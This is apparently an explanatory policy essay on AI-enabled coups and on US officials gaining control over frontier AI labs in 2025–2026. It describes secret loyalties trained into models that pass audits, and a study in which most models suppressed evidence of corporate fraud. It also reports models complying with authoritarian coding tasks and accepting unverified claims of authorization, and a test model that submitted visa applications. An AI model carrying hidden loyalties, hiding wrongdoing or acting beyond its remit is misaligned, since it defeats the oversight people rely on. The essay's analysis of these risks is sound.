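Automation also makes decisions to cooperate less independent. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers and each has a 90% chance of going along. If they decide separately, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one model do the officers' jobs, they will probably all act the same way, and the chance rises to about 90%. Real officers watch one another, as Singh found, so the chance that they all cooperate is higher than 12%. The similarity between copies could also protect the public. If the model reliably refused, every copy would refuse, and the plotters would have to retrain the model because they couldn't look for a more willing officer.

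### Three ways to do without them

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove a ruler's need for helpers, and that a very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy.

A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. A president is already commander in chief and might present the change as a way to save money or respond faster to an attack. Each replacement could seem reasonable, and the president might break no law until giving an order that the former staff would have refused. Gunitsky, who wrote about this with the security expert Bruce Schneier, adds that rulers can use AI to watch the people they keep. A system can detect a change in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own.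 Watching a colonel takes a much less capable system than replacing one, so the check that staff provide could weaken well before anyone builds AGI.

Someone who influences a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve them, and the government or army would then adopt the model in good faith. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. A disloyal model that helped build its successors might pass the loyalty on, so the plotter might need access to the training process only once. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained hidden loyalties into small open models and found that outside tests mostly missed them, while checks of the training data found them. In a classified project, the only people with access to the training data might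 answer to the suspect.

A few senior people who have exclusive access to the best AI system and decide what it works on could use its abilities in areas such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to build up their power until they can take over. They could do this without formal command of an army, and without the AI being disloyal to its developer.

How a national project would affect these dangers depends on who was plotting. The judgments in the table are rough, and they assume that a single project replaces several private labs and supplies the rest of the government with AI.

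| Who is plotting | Open loyalty | Secret loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Easier: one order can cover every agency's AI | Easier if loyal appointees run the training | Much easier: no rival lab has a comparable system |
| General | Easier only if the military writes the model's rules | Easier only if the military runs the training | Easier if the military holds the weights |
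| Agency chief | Harder: the president and other agencies would object | Easier if the agency also does the security checks | Easier if the agency decides who gets access |
| Company executive | Harder: officials would see it | Unclear: more vetting, but fewer outside experts | Unclear: officials share the system, but rivals are gone |

Nobody has measured whether the checks on presidents and generals would still work. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes the research on people using AI to seize power as largely theoretical, and no one has yet staged a coup with AI in place of soldiers.

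A national project does most to restrain company executives, whom Aschenbrenner feared, but it tends to weaken the restraints on the head of state. While the labs are separate, a lab that refuses to build an AI system personally loyal to the head of state can at least tell the public, even if a rival then agrees to build it. After a merger, a refusal inside the project would be handled as a personnel matter and might be classified.

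The check on generals depends largely on how directly the president controls the machines. An army of machines that takes its orders straight from the president's office can't mutiny, so it protects the president from a military coup. For the same reason, it would also follow the president into a coup of his own. Officials who defended this arrangement as civilian control of the military would be partly right, but it would also remove the officers who might refuse an unlawful order.

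### Why the model specification becomes a constitution

A constitution works because many officials have learned whom to obey and when to stop. If AI did their jobs, the model specification would have to include those rules. Its writers, who might be engineers at a company, would have to settle constitutional questions, including what a model does when the president and a court disagree, whether it takes orders from an official whose appointment is in dispute, and which orders it refuses from everyone.

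*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work in progress from Forethought, suggests that a project's governing board would have the final say by default. The board would decide what the model does where its specification is unclear, and it could change the specification. It would then control both the current AI and the systems that AI helps to build. Changing the specification might take a board meeting and a training run, whereas amending the US Constitution normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

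*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents serve their users but refuse to break a core set of laws, including central parts of constitutional and criminal law. It defines AI agents as systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Such systems could replace many of the officials who might now refuse an order. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that the state should verify that these agents obey the law, even when someone instructs them not to, before giving them any power.

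*Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier essay by O'Keefe, defines the idea more precisely. Whether or not its user wanted it to, the AI would follow a defined set of rules, interpret them as lawyers do, and assume that they applied to it as they would to a human. One reader objected that an AI that understood human preferences would already follow any law that was obviously good. This objection doesn't account for the danger of a coup, in which the law may have to restrain the president's own preferences.

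The proposal also requires a new legal category. A soldier who shoots civilians on an illegal order can go to prison, but an AI isn't a legal person and has no career or freedom to lose. O'Keefe and his co-authors would give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this their central innovation. Because an AI can't fear punishment, a legal duty alone would not restrain it. The restraint would have to come from training, so it would depend on whoever directs that training.

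### Who defines the law in a crisis?

A president could declare an emergency after a cyberattack and order AI systems to detain several opposition leaders as suspects. The Justice Department might say the order is lawful, a district judge might rule that it isn't, and the president might appeal. A model that follows the government's lawyers until the Supreme Court rules would carry out the arrests, but a model that obeys any judge would let one of more than 600 district judges block a response to what might be a real attack. Human officials face the same dilemma, but they don't all resolve it the same way, so some would probably stall until the courts decided. A model's developers would have to choose a single answer before anyone knew who would be president.

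The model could follow orders that a court could later undo and refuse those it couldn't. It might freeze a suspect's bank account while judges considered the case, but refuse to close a newspaper a week before an election. This rule would work well in many cases, but it would fail when waiting also causes irreversible harm, and a president who wanted obedience would have reason to describe every emergency that way.

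Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, argues that once AI refuses illegal orders, much depends on how someone turns the law into working rules. His hard cases include slow, unclear or compromised chains of command, and lawful orders that concentrate power at home, which law-following AI can't remedy. In March 1933, the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Arrests and threats had tainted the vote, but an AI that checked only for a valid statute might have obeyed every order that followed.

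In another of Davidson's cases, a model's willingness to accept retraining conflicts with its ability to prevent harm. If the model accepts retraining from anyone with the proper authority, a usurper who gains that authority can remove its objections. If it resists retraining, it might stop the usurper, but its developers could not correct it if its goals turned out to be wrong. Guarding against both a tyrant and a misaligned AI requires keeping the model correctable without giving the president sole power to correct it.

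Plotters might not need to retrain the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version, without any safeguards, that exists during training. Labs need such versions to test what a model could do if it never refused. But whoever has custody of that version would not have to get around the public version's safeguards to get help violating the Constitution.

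The proposal's supporters acknowledge that much remains unresolved. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step". In August 2025 more than forty scholars met to discuss the proposal, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes their ideas but does not present them as a consensus.

### Whether current models refuse

Tests from 2026 show that some models reliably refuse an open request to help a tyrant, but nearly all will do the same work when it looks like a routine task. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models that March on 138 scenarios based on methods that authoritarian governments have used. The scenarios included mass surveillance, disinformation, and hiding an AI's safety problems from inspectors. The requests came at six levels of difficulty, from a blunt demand to an ordinary programming job inside a system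 with an authoritarian purpose. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Hall counted a 4 or 5 as resistance.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every blunt request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. All five models did almost all of the programming jobs, even though the code's purpose was clear. For example, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. The programming results are more worrying for an automated government, because most of the work of repression is keeping files and fixing systems.

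Hall had not yet checked the AI judges' scores against human ones, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. His newsletter, Free Systems, reported that Anthropic used the test to train and evaluate Claude Opus 4.8, which scored better than earlier versions. A model can improve on a published test by learning the test, so Hall wants new scenarios that developers haven't seen. He also thinks that a lab's chief executive or a powerful official will always find a way around a model's guardrails, and that the real restraints must come from outside the model.

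PowerBench is larger and covers milder requests. Martorell and colleagues tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests from people who wanted to shift power. Some wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, some wanted someone else to lose it, and some wanted to take power from someone else for themselves. Another 192 requests did not involve shifting power but touched on other subjects that models tend to refuse.

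| What the user wanted | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something sensitive that moved no power | 20.3% |

All 24 models that Martorell and colleagues tested refused power grabs more often than any other kind of request that shifted power. Refusals of power grabs rose from 13.8% when the loser was one person to 41.3% when it was a whole society. The models gave at least some useful help with the other attempts to take power from a society, almost 59% of them. But the requests named no illegal or harmful methods, and a model that refused every attempt to take power would also refuse to help a candidate defeat an incumbent. The researchers also tested only single messages and switched off the models' reasoning. When they turned it on for eight models, refusals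 fell on average.

Depending on the model, refusal rates for the power-shifting requests ranged from about 1% to about 35%. A president needs only one compliant model, so the lowest rate may matter more than the average. Models refused users who were already dominant slightly more often than newcomers, but the effect was too small to detect within any one kind of power-shifting request.

In an automated ministry, a model would receive many of its instructions from other AI systems. Martorell and colleagues found that the odds of a model refusing to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. But *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports that AI agents with lower status in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests. Both conditions would apply in a chain of command where a model's superior was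 also an AI.

Models may also side with the institution they work for. Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, put 16 recent models in a scenario where a company would profit from hiding evidence of fraud and violence. Most chose to suppress it, though some resisted well. Because this was one invented scenario, it is weak evidence of how often models would do this in practice. It does count against the hope that AI clerks would report crimes as human whistleblowers sometimes do.

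Rulers have also needed willing staff to produce propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models using more than 2,100 real attempts by authoritarian states to influence opinion abroad. Most of the models could help such a campaign at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the original claim more harmful, while others complied but toned it down.

People who want improper help from an AI will often claim to have permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, so newer models are not always better at this. A plotter inside a government would be even harder for a model to refuse, because their credentials might be real.

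Refusals can also protect the powerful. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for material criticizing governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34% of requests about repressive jurisdictions and 14% of those about permissive ones. A model that avoids political trouble may refuse to help both secret police and dissidents, which hurts the dissidents more because the police have other resources.

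Hall also gives the case against expecting models to refuse at all. A request to improve "citizen engagement scoring" could come from an honest city government or a police state, and the model often can't distinguish the two. If it refuses, the company that trained it has overruled officials whom voters can remove. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this complaint about Anthropic's limits on military use, accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power" over how the armed forces operate. His objection is weaker when Congress, rather than the company, writes the rule.

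### Courts with AI, slow armies and private executives

Defenders of the existing checks can reply that courts and legislatures will have AI too. Judges could hear an emergency case in an hour, and congressional staff could search millions of pages of project logs for signs of abuse. This would remove much of a president's speed advantage. But if a single national project supplied the whole government, Congress and the courts would rely on the executive branch for the tools they used to oversee it.

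Better tools also wouldn't give courts a way to enforce their rulings. The US Marshals Service carries out federal court orders, but it is part of the Justice Department, and the president can dismiss the attorney general. The South Korean lawmakers, who already knew what the constitution allowed, still needed soldiers to let them vote.

Another reply is that armies take years to test and buy equipment, so a president couldn't automate one quickly. That gives Congress time to make rules before machines replace the soldiers. It's hard to say how much time, since a war or a race with China would push commanders to skip steps. A coup also doesn't require an automated army. Plotters have often needed only the forces near the capital while everyone else stayed in barracks. And someone with exclusive access to superintelligence could gain a great deal of power through persuasion and hacking before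 the army had begun to automate.

A ruler who replaces people with machines takes a risk too. Gunitsky retells a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a suspicious king has his court killed and extends himself into every corner of his capital, so that no one is left to betray him. Then he falls asleep, and his dreams begin to conspire against him. A president whose guards were AI systems would have to trust whoever trained them, and any secret loyalty in those systems would be as hard for the president to detect as for anyone else. That risk might discourage a cautious president, but it might also lead a reckless one to take personal control of the training.

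If a president doesn't control AGI, a chief executive may, and chief executives face weaker checks. Forethought points out that corporate governance was not designed to control political power and has not been tested for that purpose. A privately built AGI would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's board and shareholders. The chief executive might outwit the board, make a deal with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, it would represent a small group of wealthy owners.

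But Forethought also thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling everyone, because the company's government starts with far more force and can monitor it and intervene. An executive faces weaker checks inside the company but a stronger one outside it, as long as the government acts while it can still win. If officials take over the company's AI in time, the president gets control of it before anyone has worked out who could stop him from misusing it.

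## Have officials gained control without a merger?

By December 2026 the US government had not bought, seized or merged any frontier lab, but officials had spent a year gaining influence over the labs through contracts, export rules and pledges. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast a national project in 2024, thought a contracting relationship could count as one. His forecast is therefore easier to test by asking what power each step transferred and to whom.

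### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. According to TRT World, the Energy Department would build a single platform from the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services, AI agents and the government's scientific data. The department had 90 days to list the available computing resources and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, an official web page, lists 15 participating agencies.

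The Genesis Mission, which officials have compared to the Manhattan Project, is meant to use AI in science, not to build AGI. It also lacks the Manhattan Project's funding. Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* points out that Trump's order identified no budget or source of funds, whereas Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush at the outset that he could find the money. Power shifted mainly within the government, toward the department that now coordinates the other agencies' work, and the labs gave up nothing.

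The mission could matter more later because it gives the Energy Department practice in working with the labs. Jeremie and Edouard Harris thought the department would probably have to oversee any national AGI project. In June 2026 Trump told the department to use the mission for national security work as well.

### What the Pentagon could make Anthropic do

In early 2026 the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and killing without human oversight. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, which relays articles from Fortune and The New Stack. Fortune's AI editor thought using the act would have been "a sort of soft nationalization" of Anthropic's production.

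The act works best on scarce resources. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips, all of them booked, and the government places a priority order for 30,000. The company has to fill that order first, and the act protects it if other customers sue over the delay. The government can also use the act to finance new factories, demand information from companies, and shield some agreements between competitors from antitrust law. Congress has to renew most of these powers every few years, so it has regular chances to narrow them.

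But the Pentagon wanted Claude on different terms, not more of it. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or wants something the supplier doesn't sell. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were regular terms, and that a Claude retrained to ignore them was a product it had never offered. The government could have replied that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, or turned to its broader power to allocate a company's output. If Alan Rozenshtein is right about the act, Anthropic's retraining argument was the stronger of its two.

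Another exception covers things a company makes only for itself and hasn't sold in the past two years. It presumably wasn't written with AI in mind, but it might apply to the models that labs keep for internal use. If courts agreed, priority orders would cover the models on sale but not the most powerful ones, though the allocation power might still cover those.

The Pentagon never tested these arguments. It cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. That label is hard to reconcile with the threat, which implied that the military couldn't do without Claude. Phillip Torrone, who runs the electronics company Adafruit, described the deal that OpenAI announced hours later as having "the same red lines, just worded differently." If he is right, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed more about who could set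 the limits than about what the limits should be.

Anthropic kept control of its model but lost the department as a customer. The department could already choose its suppliers, so strictly speaking it gained no new power. However, every other lab had seen what could happen to a company that refused. OpenAI's deal went ahead, although about 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their bosses to refuse the same two uses.

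### Altman and Karp on nationalization

Sam Altman took questions on X that weekend about OpenAI's deal. He said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project." He didn't think nationalization was likely "on the current trajectory," and said a close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important. He also said he had sensed the threat of nationalization behind many of the questions.

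Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, was blunter. He said that if Silicon Valley planned to take everyone's white-collar jobs and also "screw the military," anyone who didn't expect nationalization was a fool. Palantir sells software to the military, so Karp has a commercial interest in other companies' cooperation. He expects public anger over jobs to make officials step in, which could happen well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expected them to step in because they feared China and finally understood the technology.

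Neither man is reported as saying who in the government would be in charge. Altman's remark is especially hard to interpret because he praised a government project in the same week that his company took over a rival's government work. OpenAI later discussed giving the government shares, which would tie officials more closely to the company without removing Altman.

During the same session, a developer asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would force it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. She said no and explained, "We control which models we deploy." At least on paper, OpenAI did have that control in early 2026.

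### Removing the company's veto

The administration then changed the terms for every supplier. In May 2026, the Defense Department reached agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In June, Trump signed the directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires defense and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company has the "capability" to block, disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on. It also bars companies from making material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

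The word "capability" makes the requirement stricter than "right" would. A contract can take away a company's right to switch off a model, but its engineers can still do it if the model runs on the company's computers. The simplest way for an agency to meet the requirement is to run its own copy on its own machines. The government would then hold some model weights, though not necessarily the newest ones, and the lab would keep its copy too.

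The rule on changes would make it harder for a chief executive to slip a secret loyalty into the military's model through a routine update, because officials would have to approve the update first. But it would also prevent a lab from adding a safeguard on its own if it discovered its model was helping with something illegal. Before the memorandum, a disputed military use required an officer to order it and a company to allow it. The memorandum is meant to leave the decision to the officer and the officer's superiors.

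A company that repeatedly violates this policy can lose its contracts, including work it does as a subcontractor. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report them to two of the president's assistants, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

Trump also gave the Defense Department 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which governs how much human judgment the use of force requires. Human judgment matters here because human soldiers may refuse an unlawful order. The directive is the department's own policy, so the president can have it changed without a vote in Congress. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a line of authority for pursuing "a lawful objective," and it forbids unlawful surveillance and censorship. But commanders and agency heads are responsible for enforcing those limits, and nobody outside the government can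 sue under the memorandum if they don't.

Trump's policy conflicts in one respect with the idea of a single project. The memorandum criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and directs agencies to buy from several. A government has more power over each supplier when it can switch to another, as Anthropic's recent experience had shown, and a merged lab would be much harder to replace.

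### Who may use a new model

Another set of measures gives officials a say over models before their public release. The first, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June, set up the voluntary 30-day window in which labs show their new models to the government. A rejected draft from May would have given officials up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

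The order covers only models with strong enough hacking abilities, and the test for these is classified. As Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, administers the benchmarks. Three departments share responsibility for the process and have to consult several White House officials. A lab can't run the test itself, so it relies on the government to tell it whether its model is covered.

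The executive order explicitly rules out a mandatory license or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, although some officials had compared the plan to a Food and Drug Administration for AI. So on paper, a lab could decline to take part and release its model anyway.

Export controls gave officials a stronger tool. The Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted the limits on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, writes that the restrictions began after the Pentagon called Anthropic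 a supply chain risk, and that the government never told the company the reason for them. This order of events doesn't prove that the Pentagon dispute caused the restrictions. But a company that doesn't know why it was restricted has reason to stay on good terms with officials, since it can't tell which of its actions would bring the restriction back.

Unlike the June order, these controls rest on an act of Congress, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act also makes them harder to challenge, because it exempts most export decisions from the usual court review of agency actions.

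The voluntary arrangement later began to look less voluntary. The June order asks labs to "collaborate with the government to select trusted partners" for early access, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Anthropic had been choosing such partners for its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar program, Daybreak. In July, CNBC reported that both companies' lists now needed government approval under a program called Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) notes that CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

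Both accounts could be true. No law requires a lab to submit its list, so participation is legally voluntary. But a lab that refused would still need export clearance for its next model from the same administration. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence of whether officials have ever said no, or how often they do.

If the reports are right, this is the clearest transfer of power so far. A lab could previously admit an outside partner by itself, but now an official must also agree. This requirement could keep a dangerous hacking tool from a careless company. It also lets officials decide which banks, utilities or rival firms can find their security holes first, and officials could favor their friends. The change doesn't affect how a lab uses the model internally, which the chief executive can still decide without anyone's approval.

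Outsiders can't check how officials use this power. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration finalized its testing framework in August but did not publish it. Tucker (2026) also found in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the process were confidential. Keeping a benchmark classified may be justified, because publishing it could show attackers what to look for, but it's harder to see why the public can't know who approves the lists.

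### An accord that is "morally binding"

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after several labs had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," which has made official documents harder to compare with the research literature.

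Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

- controls on a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

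All four layers are inside the company or answer to it. The auditor's findings go to the directors, and nothing in the accord gives Congress or the public a right to see them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu summarizes its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Amodei said the accord was only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

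Unlike a constitution, which limits the people who govern, this accord places no limits on the president. It doesn't obviously give him new powers either. It might still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers and has done so over broken privacy promises. If a lab advertised its audits and never held them, the commission might have a case. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, soon became one of the officials in charge of the accord.

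### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in early October to coordinate the government's AI policy. *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (Gulf News, 2026) lists four leaders: Ferguson; Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report directly to "the President of the United States (ME!)" and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

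All four leaders hold posts that require Senate confirmation, the one safeguard Aschenbrenner proposed for the heads of a national project, but senators confirmed them for other jobs. When senators questioned Clayton in July, months before the force existed, they asked about running the intelligence agencies. Trump can remove any of the four from the force by announcement, just as he appointed them, so its deciding group consists of Trump alone.

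Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. It can't fine a company, subpoena its records or stop a training run. It depends on persuasion and on the powers of its leaders' own offices. Michael, Ferguson and Bessent all have some powers that AI companies would worry about.

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force had commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks, including "model control and accountability." The force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and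 the national cyber director would oversee the accord, and Michael would build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned all the companies that late reports and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," but they did not announce a penalty.

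Clayton might also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Stockbrokers already have a similar body, but Congress gave it the power to fine or expel members, and a government agency supervises it. Without a statute, an AI body could expel a lab only from a voluntary association.

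In early December the force set the accord's first deadlines. By the end of the month, each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these pledges are still voluntary and that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor by the deadline and still have no audit findings a year later.

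The company also chooses the auditor. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and few firms know how to test a frontier model. In *Schellman CEO*, a column for Fortune, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although her company sells accredited audits of this kind, so she would profit from stricter rules on who may do the work.

The reporting system probably gives officials more power than the audits do. Until 2026, officials mostly learned of a lab's accidents when the lab chose to disclose them. If Michael's system works, the Pentagon will learn early of every serious failure at six competing companies, including failures that their rivals, investors and customers don't know about. That helps the government respond to a real danger, but it also gives officials private information they could use to pressure each company.

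### A request to stop research

According to a New York Times report relayed in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), the National Security Agency asked the two companies in December to pause this research and wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government before the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

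This measure concerned the research itself, whereas the others mostly concerned finished models. It was only a request, and the companies don't appear to have granted it in full. But the same agency runs the classified test that determines which models are covered, so a lab has reason to please it.

The agency has mixed interests because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. If the labs had agreed to everything, a few employees and one intelligence agency would have known how to break codes that everyone else still trusted. There may be good reasons for such secrecy while engineers replace the weak codes, but the arrangement would still resemble the Manhattan Project, with knowledge of a new weapon confined to a small group that Congress had no part in choosing.

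### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but members have made three major proposals, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | How the regulator could stop a model | What sets it apart |
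|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised) | By blocking a model it considers dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | By withholding approval, which an advanced model would need before release | The developer has to wait for a yes |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | By blocking a model, or by limiting how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies, and liability for what models do unintentionally to third parties |

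The important difference is whether a developer must get approval or the regulator must act to block a model. When approval is required, the regulator can stop a model by doing nothing, and an understaffed office would stop many. Blocking a model requires a decision, and a company could then challenge the reasons in court. Without safety standards, the regulator would largely decide what "dangerous" means, so the FRONTIER Act might leave officials more discretion than a stricter bill would.

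The power to block releases gives officials little control over a model that the company never meant to release. Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would give officials the most power inside the labs, because resident evaluators could see internal models and the government could slow their development. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, around when Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion.

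All three would place the regulator in a department whose secretary the president can fire. Unless the final text protected the regulator, a president could order it to approve a friendly lab's model and block a critic's. A statute would still improve on Gold Eagle in some ways, because officials would have to issue a decision that a lab could appeal and a congressional committee could question. When a lab gives in to an informal request, there is often no decision for a court to review.

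### How much of the forecast came true

Aschenbrenner was right that the state would become closely involved with the labs at about this time, and especially right about the role of intelligence officials. He had said they would at least handle security and access, and by the end of 2026 the director of national intelligence chaired the main AI task force and the National Security Agency administered the tests. The June memorandum also offers willing companies help with vetting staff and protecting data centers, a mild version of the security he wanted. He expected the labs to merge "voluntarily," and if CNBC's sources are right, the labs' submission of partner lists is voluntary in much the same sense.

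His larger prediction has not come true. The labs still compete, Congress has not appropriated trillions, and no group of researchers has moved to a secure site. He could still be right, since he gave the project until 2028 to start. But the policy of buying from several suppliers makes a merger look less likely, and an accord that relies on self-policing gives the government far less control than running the work would. He also expected a somber mood in Washington around now, but Trump responded to the worst run of safety failures so far by asking the companies for optimism.

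The table shows what changed at each step. Most of the changes concern who can use a model, and none lets officials order a training run.

| Step | Power affected | Who gained | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Coordination of federal data and computers | Energy Department | Executive order |
| Supply chain label, early 2026 | Exclusion of a lab from defense work | Defense Department | Procurement law |
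| Export limits, lifted in June 2026 | Who may receive a model | Commerce Department | Statute |
| June order | An early look at new models | The National Security Agency and other agencies | Executive order and the labs' consent |
| June memorandum | Control over military copies and changes to them | Defense and intelligence agencies | Contracts |
| Gold Eagle, July | Approval of early users, reportedly | White House | The labs' consent |
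| Accord and Force, from September | Supervision of safety pledges and incident reports | The president's appointees | The labs' consent |
| Cryptography request, December | A pause in research | Nobody so far | A request |

Congress wrote the statutes in this list before this problem arose, to manage suppliers and exports. Officials have used or threatened to use them to win cooperation on matters they don't cover. Trump's newer arrangements rest on his own orders and the companies' consent. A lab's position therefore depends heavily on its relationship with one administration. Anthropic went from supply chain risk to signatory of the accord in about seven months, although Basu still calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman," and no change in the law explains the shift.

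Aschenbrenner argued that the country would need the government for this work "regardless of the Administration," but the powers officials have gained depend almost completely on the administration. A new president would not need Congress to abolish the Super Intelligence Force on the first day, or to keep it and appoint four loyalists.

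## Can one project be designed so that no small group controls it?

The next president would inherit most of the powers over AI labs that officials gained in 2025 and 2026. A single AGI project therefore needs checks that would still work under a president who disliked them. In their essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask what would make a very powerful project obey its own rules, and say they had not seen a convincing answer. Some later designs do better, mainly because they rely on keys and chips as well as votes.

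### Confirming leaders and firing them

Leopold Aschenbrenner's main safeguard is Senate confirmation of the project's key officials, but senators would vote only on appointments, not on dismissals. If a director refuses an order, the president can fire them the same day, and the next director will know the reason. The president may not have to wait for the Senate to confirm a replacement, since an acting official can often fill the vacancy for months.

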